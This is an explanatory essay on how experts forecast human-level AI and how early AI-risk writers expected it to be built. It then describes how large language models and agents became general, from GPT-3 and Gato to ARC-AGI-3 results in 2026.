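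A survey at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009 produced much earlier dates. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 attendees when AI would reach four milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, warns in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that people who attend a conference on general AI are probably unusually optimistic about it. Some participants were also unsure how long the test conversation should last, which matters because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

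Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the community blog LessWrong, emailed experts in 2011 and 2012 to ask when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, of whom only 20 gave a full set of dates. The interviewees included builders of general AI and researchers in other areas, and the wording of the questions changed during the series.

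Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 was the largest of the three. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 people replied.

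| Survey | Replies | Target | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Kruel (2011–12) | 20 | Matching people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13), everyone | 170 | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| The same survey, most-cited authors only | 29 | Most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

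*All dates are medians.*

Attendees of the general AI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies in the largest survey, which may have made its predicted dates earlier. Sceptics may also have been more reluctant to take part, as Dreyfus was. Müller and Bostrom tested this by urging 28 people who had not replied to do so, but only three did, too few to settle the question. Even so, the most-cited authors, most of whom did technical work in mainstream AI, gave a median date only ten years later than the whole sample.

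On average, respondents also put the chance that advanced AI would have a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at 31%, and the most-cited authors put it at 21%. At AGI-09, four of the 21 people surveyed put the chance of a bad outcome above 60%, regardless of who built the first machine to pass the test.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most, and let people tick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine many mental abilities in one system) and algorithms learned from the brain, both with 42%. Only 21% ticked logic-based systems, the approach of McCarthy and Lenat. About a third ticked methods that were still completely unknown, and 18% said no method would ever work. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Deep learning depends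 on all three, but the published figures do not show how many people ticked them together. One respondent complained that the list had no box for machine learning in general.

The attendees of AGI-09 had similar hopes. Most favoured designs that combined several approaches, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which a huge increase in funding would not produce. These views are close to the architecture belief. One attendee, however, departed from the late-language belief, suggesting that better language processing might let a machine pass a school exam for eight- or nine-year-olds without being as intelligent as a child of that age.

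### From brittle to distant to harmless

If hand-written rules can never produce general intelligence, anyone who wants to build general AI will have to do it some other way. To conclude that general AI is far off, a sceptic also has to claim that every other available method would fail, or that finding a better one would take a long time.

In 2009 there was some evidence for the first of these, since neural networks had been around for decades and had produced nothing general. But on Selman's account, researchers had tried them with far too little data and computing power. Their failure at that scale was good evidence about the future only if scale mattered little. The architecture belief implies that scale matters little, so the sceptics' forecast relied on that belief as well as on the record of brittle programs.

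The other possibility is that general AI needs a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind", where steady work will reach the goal, and "insight", where someone has to think of something unexpected. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. They compared it with guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then unproved. McCarthy, who thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". The architecture belief supports a range that wide better than it supports a confident "not soon". Decades without a breakthrough are some reason to expect a long wait, but the breakthrough could still come soon.

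Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a poor record. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 of them, made between 1950 and 2012. The experts' dates were spread about as widely as everyone else's, and over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. This record is a reason to doubt both the optimists' dates and any certainty that AI was more than a lifetime away. Views about method also seemed to have little effect on the dates. Müller and Bostrom found no link worth reporting between the approaches people selected in their survey and the years they gave.

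Kruel's interviews show most clearly the last step in the sceptics' reasoning, from believing that AI was distant to believing that it was harmless. He asked people to suppose that someone had built a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, and to estimate the probability that it would cause human extinction. The answer should not depend on how soon such a machine might exist. Yet in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, the AI researcher Paul Cohen replied, "From where I sit today, near zero." Cohen thought that "generality is hard, specialization is easy", and that general reasoning was still well beyond the field's grasp. He also thought that a machine able to read and understand would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. His confidence therefore seems to have come largely from his belief that such a machine was far off, along with a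 belief that people were more likely to destroy themselves first.

Two other interviewees, Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%, but neither thought researchers should have to prove an AI safe before building it. Wang expected an AI's behaviour to depend heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly, as they do with children. Hall thought ordinary testing and quality control would be enough, and that extinction was conceivable mainly if some military built AI into a doomsday device.

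William Uther gave both kinds of reason. He thought machines much smarter than people were far enough away that the problem wasn't urgent, and he wanted only a few researchers to work on it. He also argued that most of the field was building tools that carry out given tasks and have no motives of their own, and that an off switch "isn't hard to build in". If general AI came sooner than he expected, he would be wrong about the urgency, but that alone wouldn't refute his claims about motives and off switches.

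## How did early writers on AI risk expect general intelligence to be built?

Dreyfus called his 1965 paper "Alchemy and AI" because he thought the field was on a hopeless path. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, made the same comparison but found it hopeful. He wrote that alchemists had memorised recipes for centuries without success, but that chemistry became much easier once scientists achieved insight. Both thought that programs built from hand-written facts would stay narrow. Dreyfus concluded that digital machines were near their limit, while Yudkowsky concluded that researchers did not yet understand intelligence and should try to.

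The early writers on AI risk could therefore agree with the sceptics about existing machines and still worry about future ones. They disagreed with one another about what would replace the hand-written programs. Some expected a carefully designed mind with many parts, while others expected faster computers and a few learning rules borrowed from the brain.

### A mind made of parts

Yudkowsky (2002) gave the most detailed design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He started from the human brain, whose cortex has 52 anatomically distinct areas, and argued that intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another.

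By parts, Yudkowsky meant something like organs, not separate skills such as one module for chess and another for cooking. The heart supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than serving one activity, such as chasing prey, and a person without one would die, not just run more slowly. For the same reason, he did not think anyone could get general intelligence by combining programs that each handled one kind of problem. He suspected that specialised programs could not even reach humanlike performance in most single fields. Where one did succeed, as Deep Blue had in chess, it used a method very different from a person's.

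Yudkowsky blamed many of the field's failures on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process behind all of intelligence. Researchers had placed this hope in deduction, parallel processing and randomness, each time promising that everything else would follow. He thought this habit also wasted good work. He admired EURISKO, Lenat's program that invented its own rules of thumb, and complained that researchers had treated it as a failed theory instead of reusing its methods. Even Lenat did not seem to have reused them in Cyc.

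Yudkowsky's own design had five levels, each built on the one below:

1. **Code** is the program's instructions and data. It corresponds to the neurons in a brain.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as sight and hearing, which pick out features like edges and motion.
3. **Concepts** are patterns that the mind learns from experience and stores for reuse, such as "red" or "light bulb".
4. **Thoughts** are temporary structures built from concepts. His typical example was a sentence.
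5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

To show how much happens between the levels, Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. In less than a second, his mind had worked out that "triangular" described shape and not colour, turned a flat triangle into a solid, and rounded off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. A program that stores "light bulb" as a bare label, linked only to other labels, lacks the information to do any of this. Yudkowsky said that the exercise illustrated his theory but was not evidence for it.

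He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to build the upper levels without the lower ones. Suppose some programmers do not know how a computer adds, and try to build an expert system for arithmetic. They enter the facts that two and two make four, that 21 and 16 make 37, and so on. To cover the numbers an ordinary computer chip then handled, they would need 18 billion billion entries. They would soon have a "common-sense problem" and a frame problem for addition. Hopeful futurists would tell them that earlier projects had failed for lack of computing power, when they actually need a short procedure that works on the digits.

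Yudkowsky believed that many cases of the real frame problem had the same cause. If you travel from A to B and then from B to C, you have travelled from A to C. A logic program needs a rule to conclude this, but a person can see that it's true by picturing the route. McCarthy had looked for a better logic, while Yudkowsky wanted a layer underneath the logic that would make most such rules unnecessary. He admitted that his analogy might be unfair and that it did not prove AI's real troubles came from missing levels.

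Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn a great deal, rather than have programmers write its whole mind by hand. He wrote that the second-worst error in AI was failing to separate what programmers can build in from what the machine has to learn. People are born with the machinery for seeing but learn about butterflies by looking at them, and he thought a butterfly concept written by a programmer would always be poorer than a learned one. In 2008, during a long debate with Robin Hanson on their blog, he said he expected an AI to start with substantially less built-in information than a baby has. His version of the architecture belief was that this learning would make no progress without the right framework around it.

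His evidence for that was limited. He had no working system, and the anatomy of the brain is consistent with several conclusions. The adult brain has specialised areas, but if learning produces most of that specialisation, an engineer might be able to start with a simpler design and not have to build in equivalents of each area.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky thought engineers had one large advantage over evolution, which cannot plan ahead and so produced complicated animals first and general intelligence last. In his plan for a seed AI, engineers would start with a general mind that was complete but very stupid, and then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

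At first the programmers would do almost all the work. The young AI could only improve small parts of itself for which they had given it a clear measure of success, such as the speed of a routine. But once the AI had improved a part, that part was partly its own work, and if the AI later became smarter, it could improve the part again. After the AI had reworked enough of its parts in this way, an improvement in one place might make the whole system smart enough to notice possibilities it had missed before, and the process could become self-sustaining.

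Human culture also builds on itself, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed roughly the same for tens of thousands of years. A seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky said that no known process in nature worked like this, so the growth of human culture was a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Early progress might be slower than exponential and later progress faster.

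He also warned that self-improvement would follow from a working general intelligence and was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". By his own account, the seed AI idea did not solve the hard part, which was getting all five levels to work together for the first time. One of his early milestones was a program that could recognize by itself that two differently written pieces of code served the same purpose, which he noted no AI of 2002 could do.

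Yudkowsky expected more hardware to make a great difference at this later stage, when a machine already had the right design. A project that showed a striking result might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times more hardware. By his figures, the front part of the brain had grown about sixfold over the five million years that led to modern humans, while computer chips at the time took about four years to improve by the same factor.

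### What Yudkowsky said about neural networks

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter grouped neural networks with other tools that work by themselves, which a programmer can set up in an afternoon and train on any problem where the available computing power allows gradual progress. He called such tools "generically intelligent" but warned that "genericity is not the same as generality." For example, the training method behind LeNet-5, which read cheques, could also have produced a speech recogniser, but these would have been two separate programs with one skill each. He accepted that networks might help support the early stages of a general system, but not that they could replace it.

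This was accurate for the networks of 2002, but as a prediction it depended on the assumption that a generic method would keep producing narrow results however much computing power and material people gave it. His only argument for this was his general case that a mind needs many parts.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a conversation in which someone asks whether Yudkowsky uses neural networks, and he answers, "I think emphatically not." The other man protests that networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that not knowing how a program works cannot be what makes it work. He then lists five popular plans for building AI:

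- Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complex enough for intelligence to emerge.
- Enter a huge number of common-sense facts, as Lenat was doing.
- Scan a human brain and copy it.
- Simulate evolution on an enormous computer.

He objected to all five because they let people believe they could build an AI without understanding intelligence, though he immediately added that this belief was "not necessarily false". He said the last two plans would work eventually, though evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He did not predict whether neural networks would succeed or fail. In another post that year, he wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but that this alone did not justify any particular conclusion.

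Readers have argued since about how wrong he was. His defenders point out that he was attacking a bad reason for confidence in neural networks, their resemblance to the brain, and that neural networks could still work even if that reason was bad. This fairly describes some passages, but he also wrote that hopes tend to be unjustified without insight, and he compared researchers who lacked it to alchemists. The most natural reading is that he expected people to reach general AI by understanding it first, though he did not rule out neural networks. He still expected this in 2011, when he described the likely builders as a small team with some "new deep insights".

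When LessWrong reran *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* for discussion, one reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand but that work better than the alternatives. This was a good objection even given the systems of the time, because designers can understand a training procedure well without understanding what it produces. Yudkowsky's comparison with alchemy barely allowed for that possibility.

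In the post, he also made an argument about safety that did not depend on his forecast. He told the man in the conversation that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds to predict a good outcome. He kept this argument when he changed his mind about how general intelligence would be built. In a 2023 TED talk, he complained that modern systems were "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that nobody understood. He also guessed that a machine smarter than humanity was between zero and two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer.

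### Intelligence in one formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did what Yudkowsky had warned against and looked for a single principle. In 2007 they proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game, a maze or a job. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.

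K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has half that. The symbol Σ means adding up the weighted results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps its total reward within the limit. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

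Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a complicated equation fits the same numbers and gives 58 instead.

The formula puts narrow and general systems on one scale. Deep Blue would score very well in chess, but chess has only a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter compared it with a basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. This learner could never beat Kasparov, but its total score would be higher than Deep Blue's. A version that remembered its last two steps would score higher, and one that also planned ahead would score higher again.

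AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Some people objected that no formula could define intelligence. Legg told the magazine *The World of Intelligence* (2005) that this was more a position of principle than a specific criticism, and that human intelligence was just one case of a broader concept.

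Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. He was replying to a different theory, but AIXI has the same weakness as a guide for engineers. AIXI does, however, weaken the claim that general intelligence must by its nature consist of many parts, because one short rule would be enough with unlimited computing power. The brain's many parts may be a way of coping with limited power, in which case the number of parts an AI needs could depend on how much power its builders have.

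The definition also applies regardless of how the agent works internally. A hand-built mind, a neural network and a person pressing buttons would all count, as long as they collected the rewards.

### Computing power and the brain

Other writers started from hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field might arrive by about 2033. He based the forecast on an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

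Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec got a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by calculating how much computing a program needed to match the retina and scaling that up to the whole brain. He chose the retina because engineers knew how to copy its work in robot vision. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

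On this view, AI had disappointed people because its computers were too weak. Moravec pointed out that the machines used in AI research had been stuck for decades at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the power of an insect's brain. Computers were getting cheaper, but budgets were shrinking just as fast, so researchers went from using $10 million machines in the 1960s to personal computers in the 1990s. When the available power finally rose, machines began to read text and recognise speech. Yudkowsky aimed his joke about futurists and addition at explanations like this one.

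Bostrom knew hardware was not enough. He thought Cyc, which people had "spoon-fed" information for over a decade, would hardly convince a sceptic, and he preferred systems that learn as a child does, by dealing with people and objects. He also doubted back-propagation, which worked for neural networks of up to a few thousand neurons but, he wrote, "doesn't scale well". It also needed someone to supply the right answer for every output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. He hoped neuroscience would find something better.

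Bostrom was optimistic that scientists would learn the brain's basic principles because he thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules and rather little inborn structure. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one piece of cortex can take on another's function, its specialisation cannot be fixed in advance. Bostrom made a "wild guess" that scientists would know enough of these principles by about 2012.

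*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later LessWrong essay, describes the split as one between two theories of the mind. In the first, popularised by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolution equipped people with many specialised mental programs. In the second, people start with a general learning system and acquire most of their specialised programs through experience. The essay traces LessWrong's outlook to Cosmides and Tooby, whom Yudkowsky had cited in 2002. It argues for the second theory, citing a later version of the ferret experiment and the success of deep learning. Yudkowsky does not fit the first theory exactly, since he wanted an AI to learn its own concepts, but he expected engineers to design much more of the system than Bostrom did.

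Bostrom's hardware forecast proved accurate. In 2005 he added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power on schedule. He also noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Matching the brain's raw power was evidently not enough, at least at the lower estimate and without a better idea of what software to run. In 2008 he clarified that he had only been outlining the case for early superintelligence, and that he put its probability by 2033 below 50%.

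Kurzweil relied on trends even more heavily. According to Bostrom's (2009) summary, he predicted a singularity before the middle of the century based on exponential growth in several technologies. Such trends can show when a certain amount of computing will become affordable, but they are much less useful for predicting what people will manage to do with it.

Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel thought a mind needs several kinds of machinery, but he was more willing to build it from existing methods. His Novamente system combined probabilistic logic with a search method that evolved small programs, and both worked on a shared store of knowledge. He was also director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, so that small organisation had advocates of both approaches.

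### Language as a late achievement

These writers seldom said outright that AI would acquire language late, because few people around them would have disputed it. They implied it by the order in which they expected abilities to arrive.

In Yudkowsky's five levels of intelligence, sentences belong to the level of thoughts. To understand a sentence, a machine must already have senses and learned concepts, and must use them to build a mental image. Only deliberation comes after thoughts, so a machine that really understood English would have nearly everything a general intelligence needs. Yudkowsky had little respect for programs that only seemed to understand, and wrote that a classical AI with a symbol called "hamburger" "knows nothing about hamburgers".

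He thought programming ability might come sooner, because a machine with a special sense for computer code, comparable to sight in people, might outdo human programmers while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. If so, an AI could become good at rewriting itself before it was much good at conversation.

Legg and Hutter had to decide how an agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one purpose. People can tell each other what they want, but Legg and Hutter considered a high level of language "too strong an assumption" to make about an agent, and noted that explanations do not work very well on dogs and cats. They chose a reward signal because even a simple agent could use it. Their framework allows an agent to be considerably intelligent without understanding any language.

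Lenat, from the opposite camp, had similarly argued that a machine needs common sense before it can read. Bostrom's childlike machine is weaker evidence. It would presumably learn to speak as it grew up, but Bostrom did not say how far its other abilities would have to develop first.

Yudkowsky still held a similar view in 2010, when he compared understanding an English sentence with controlling the destiny of the Earth. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the same institute after it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since admitted that GPT-level language ability came earlier than expected.

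If the first powerful machines would not understand ordinary language, programmers could not just tell them what people wanted. Programmers would have to write the goal in code, or set up rewards and hope the machines learned the right goal from them.

### Who held which belief

Yudkowsky's 2002 design has a place for such a goal. At the top is a description of what the AI values for its own sake, and anything else is desirable to the extent that the AI predicts it will help bring that about. He likened this description to a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, with the agent aiming for the highest score. He conceded that it might look like another oversimplified definition from old-fashioned AI, "but for once" he defended it. He thought the description's content could stay open to revision, since a mind might treat its current morals as an approximation to something it could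 still reason about.

| | Brittleness belief | Architecture belief | Written-goal belief | Late-language belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes, though the AI might refine the goal | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, for specialised systems such as Deep Blue | Their definition does not require it | In part: the agent always seeks reward, but the environment decides what earns it | Yes, in their choice of reward over language |
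| Bostrom | Yes | Weakly: a few learning rules and a suitable starting structure | Probably: he discussed arranging an AI's motives by "suitable programming" | Unclear |

Moravec and Kurzweil were further from the architecture belief than anyone in the table, and Goertzel was close to Yudkowsky on it.

In *FAQ*, a 1998 post, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could be a classical AI, a neural network or a combination of the two. He argued that it would follow soon after human-level AI, whatever the design. Even if nobody improved the software, a computer twice as fast would run the same mind at twice the speed, and once one machine had mastered a skill, its owners could copy the program or the network's weights to other machines.

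## How did trained systems become general, and are they still brittle?

In 1997, Bostrom doubted that back-propagation could lead to general intelligence, partly because somebody had to supply the right answer for every output. Ordinary text solved this problem. When a network has to guess the next word of a sentence that someone has already written, the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to supply it.

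### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model is a neural network that learns by making such guesses. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on a passage is:

Loss = −Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and Σ means adding up the results for the whole passage. A token that the network gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the loss, while one it gave only 1/1,024 adds 10. Back-propagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, as it did in LeNet-5.

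At first a network can reduce its loss by learning which words are common and which tend to occur together. After that, it needs other knowledge and skills to reduce the loss further. A network will predict the word after "The capital of Peru is" better if its weights hold some geography, and the digits after "48 plus 76 is" better if it can add. If a page gives the same text in English and then French, a network that can translate will predict the French better. Programmers do not have to list these skills or write a separate loss for each.

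Lenat had ruled out starting with reading because he assumed that a reader needs to understand a good deal before text is useful. A network can start with no understanding, learn a little from crude patterns, and use that to learn more from harder passages.

The text also has to cover a great deal. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe how they trained GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI. They filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes, added books and Wikipedia, and trained the model on 300 billion tokens.

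People still needed a way to get the network to use a particular skill. Engineers had usually trained a language model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, so each new task needed its own examples and training. With GPT-3, they could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and leave the last one unfinished for the model to complete.

One test was to predict the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage ended after one word, so GPT-3 gave some probability to longer continuations, and it got 76.2% right. With the same weights, it got 86.4% right when the prompt contained several passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word.

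This is called in-context learning. It probably works because many training documents repeat a task, such as a page of sums or a list of corrected spellings, and a network that picks up the pattern can better predict the rest of the document. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training.

### GPT-3 and the effect of size

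OpenAI trained eight networks on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million weights and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion. All were transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, so the comparison mainly showed the effect of size.

The loss fell smoothly, by about the same proportion for each tenfold increase in computing power. Some skills appeared more suddenly. The network with 13 billion weights was poor at arithmetic, while GPT-3 reliably added two-digit numbers and usually got three-digit sums right. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions on a trivia test, more than earlier systems trained specifically for it.

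Other researchers had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", because doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on the last-word test. GPT-3 beat the previous best score on that test by 18 points. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from a larger network and more data. The architecture belief had implied that scaling alone would not produce such abilities.

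GPT-3's performance was also very uneven. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and the researchers could not find a prompt that helped.

### One network for games, pictures and a robot arm

GPT-3 handled only text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) used the same method to train Gato, a network that could also caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They kept it small, at 1.2 billion weights, so that it could control a robot in real time.

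Gato processed text, pictures, game controls and robot movements as one kind of sequence. Text became tokens with numbers below 32,000, and a button press in a game became a number below 1,024. Each movement of a robot's joints was rounded to one of 1,024 steps, and pictures went in as small squares of pixels. Gato learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action.

Gato learned the games by training to continue records of specialist programs playing them, not by trial and error. Most of those programs were good at only one task. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games.

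Gato thus combined the skills of hundreds of narrow programs, an approach that had not worked with the expert systems of the 1980s. Reed and colleagues could do this because they combined records of the programs' behaviour, which fit into one format, rather than the programs' inner workings.

Gato was a learned generalist in the full sense, since the same weights handled all 604 tasks. But its training data covered every one of them, and specialist systems usually remained better. The results showed that one network could be broad, but they gave little evidence about how well it would do on tasks outside its training data.

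### A test of common sense falls

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators had by then become the model for a test of this ability. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar sentence in 1972. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history.

The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Every question comes in a pair like this, so a program that always picks the nearest noun will get half of them right, the same as guessing. The test's designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by counting which words often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast"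 in "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast."

At a 2016 contest on pronoun problems, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions, and in November another scored 90.1%. Both were language models trained on large amounts of text and then trained further on pronoun problems. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% the next year without this further training. Some of the questions were in its training data, but this had little effect on the score.

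Several people had expected machines to pass the test without a breakthrough in common sense. One was Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI programs lacked real understanding. He warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had collaborated with Levesque, concluded that Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it, but they now thought this was a mistake.

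A harder set of questions supports them. Its makers used software to remove sentences with give-away patterns. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on the remaining questions, while people scored 94%, so some of GPT-3's success on the original test probably came from such patterns.

Hofstadter's warning fits GPT-3 less well than it fits the systems of 2019. He expected a tool for one narrow problem, but GPT-3 used the same weights to resolve pronouns, translate, answer trivia questions and add. The belief that machines would master language late held up worse. GPT-3 handled ordinary English well but still got many five-digit sums wrong, so fluent language arrived long before anything close to general intelligence.

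### Paid work and a famous proof

By late 2026, models could do much more than answer short questions. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who had done the work for pay, and half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges compared its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeded if a reasonable client would have accepted its work.

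In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the company's page of the same name. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The projects excluded physical work and jobs that required talking to the client, so they left out some of the unpredictable parts of freelance work. But they covered 23 categories of work, and the firms of the 1980s would have needed a separate expert system for each.

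In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used in 2014 as their example of a problem that needs an unpredictable insight.

### Games without instructions

A machine might do all this and still be brittle if it succeeds only on problems like those in its training. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to check for this. In the first version, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private questions scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the tests.

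According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% on the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much computing power. o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles, but the sudden jump still needs an explanation. Larger networks alone had not been enough, and the main difference was that o3 had learned to write out a long chain of working before it answered.

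ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ordinary people could solve all of the games, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at launch that every leading model scored below 1%.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, then reviewed 160 recordings of two models playing the games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases where the models correctly identified what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes a model dropped a correct idea, and sometimes it settled on a wrong one and kept using it.

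The next model from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8% on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the difficulty to the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The Decoder explained that the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material when it grew too long, and the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard harness to compare companies fairly.

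Scores then rose quickly in both setups.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Harness with the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. ARC Prize had also counted the moves used by about 500 members of the public. GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features on, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it was not winning by trying everything.

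Either column could be the better measure of generality. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also play badly, which is a reason to prefer the higher scores. But the standard harness lets a model write notes to itself, and a general intelligence should be able to write good enough notes.

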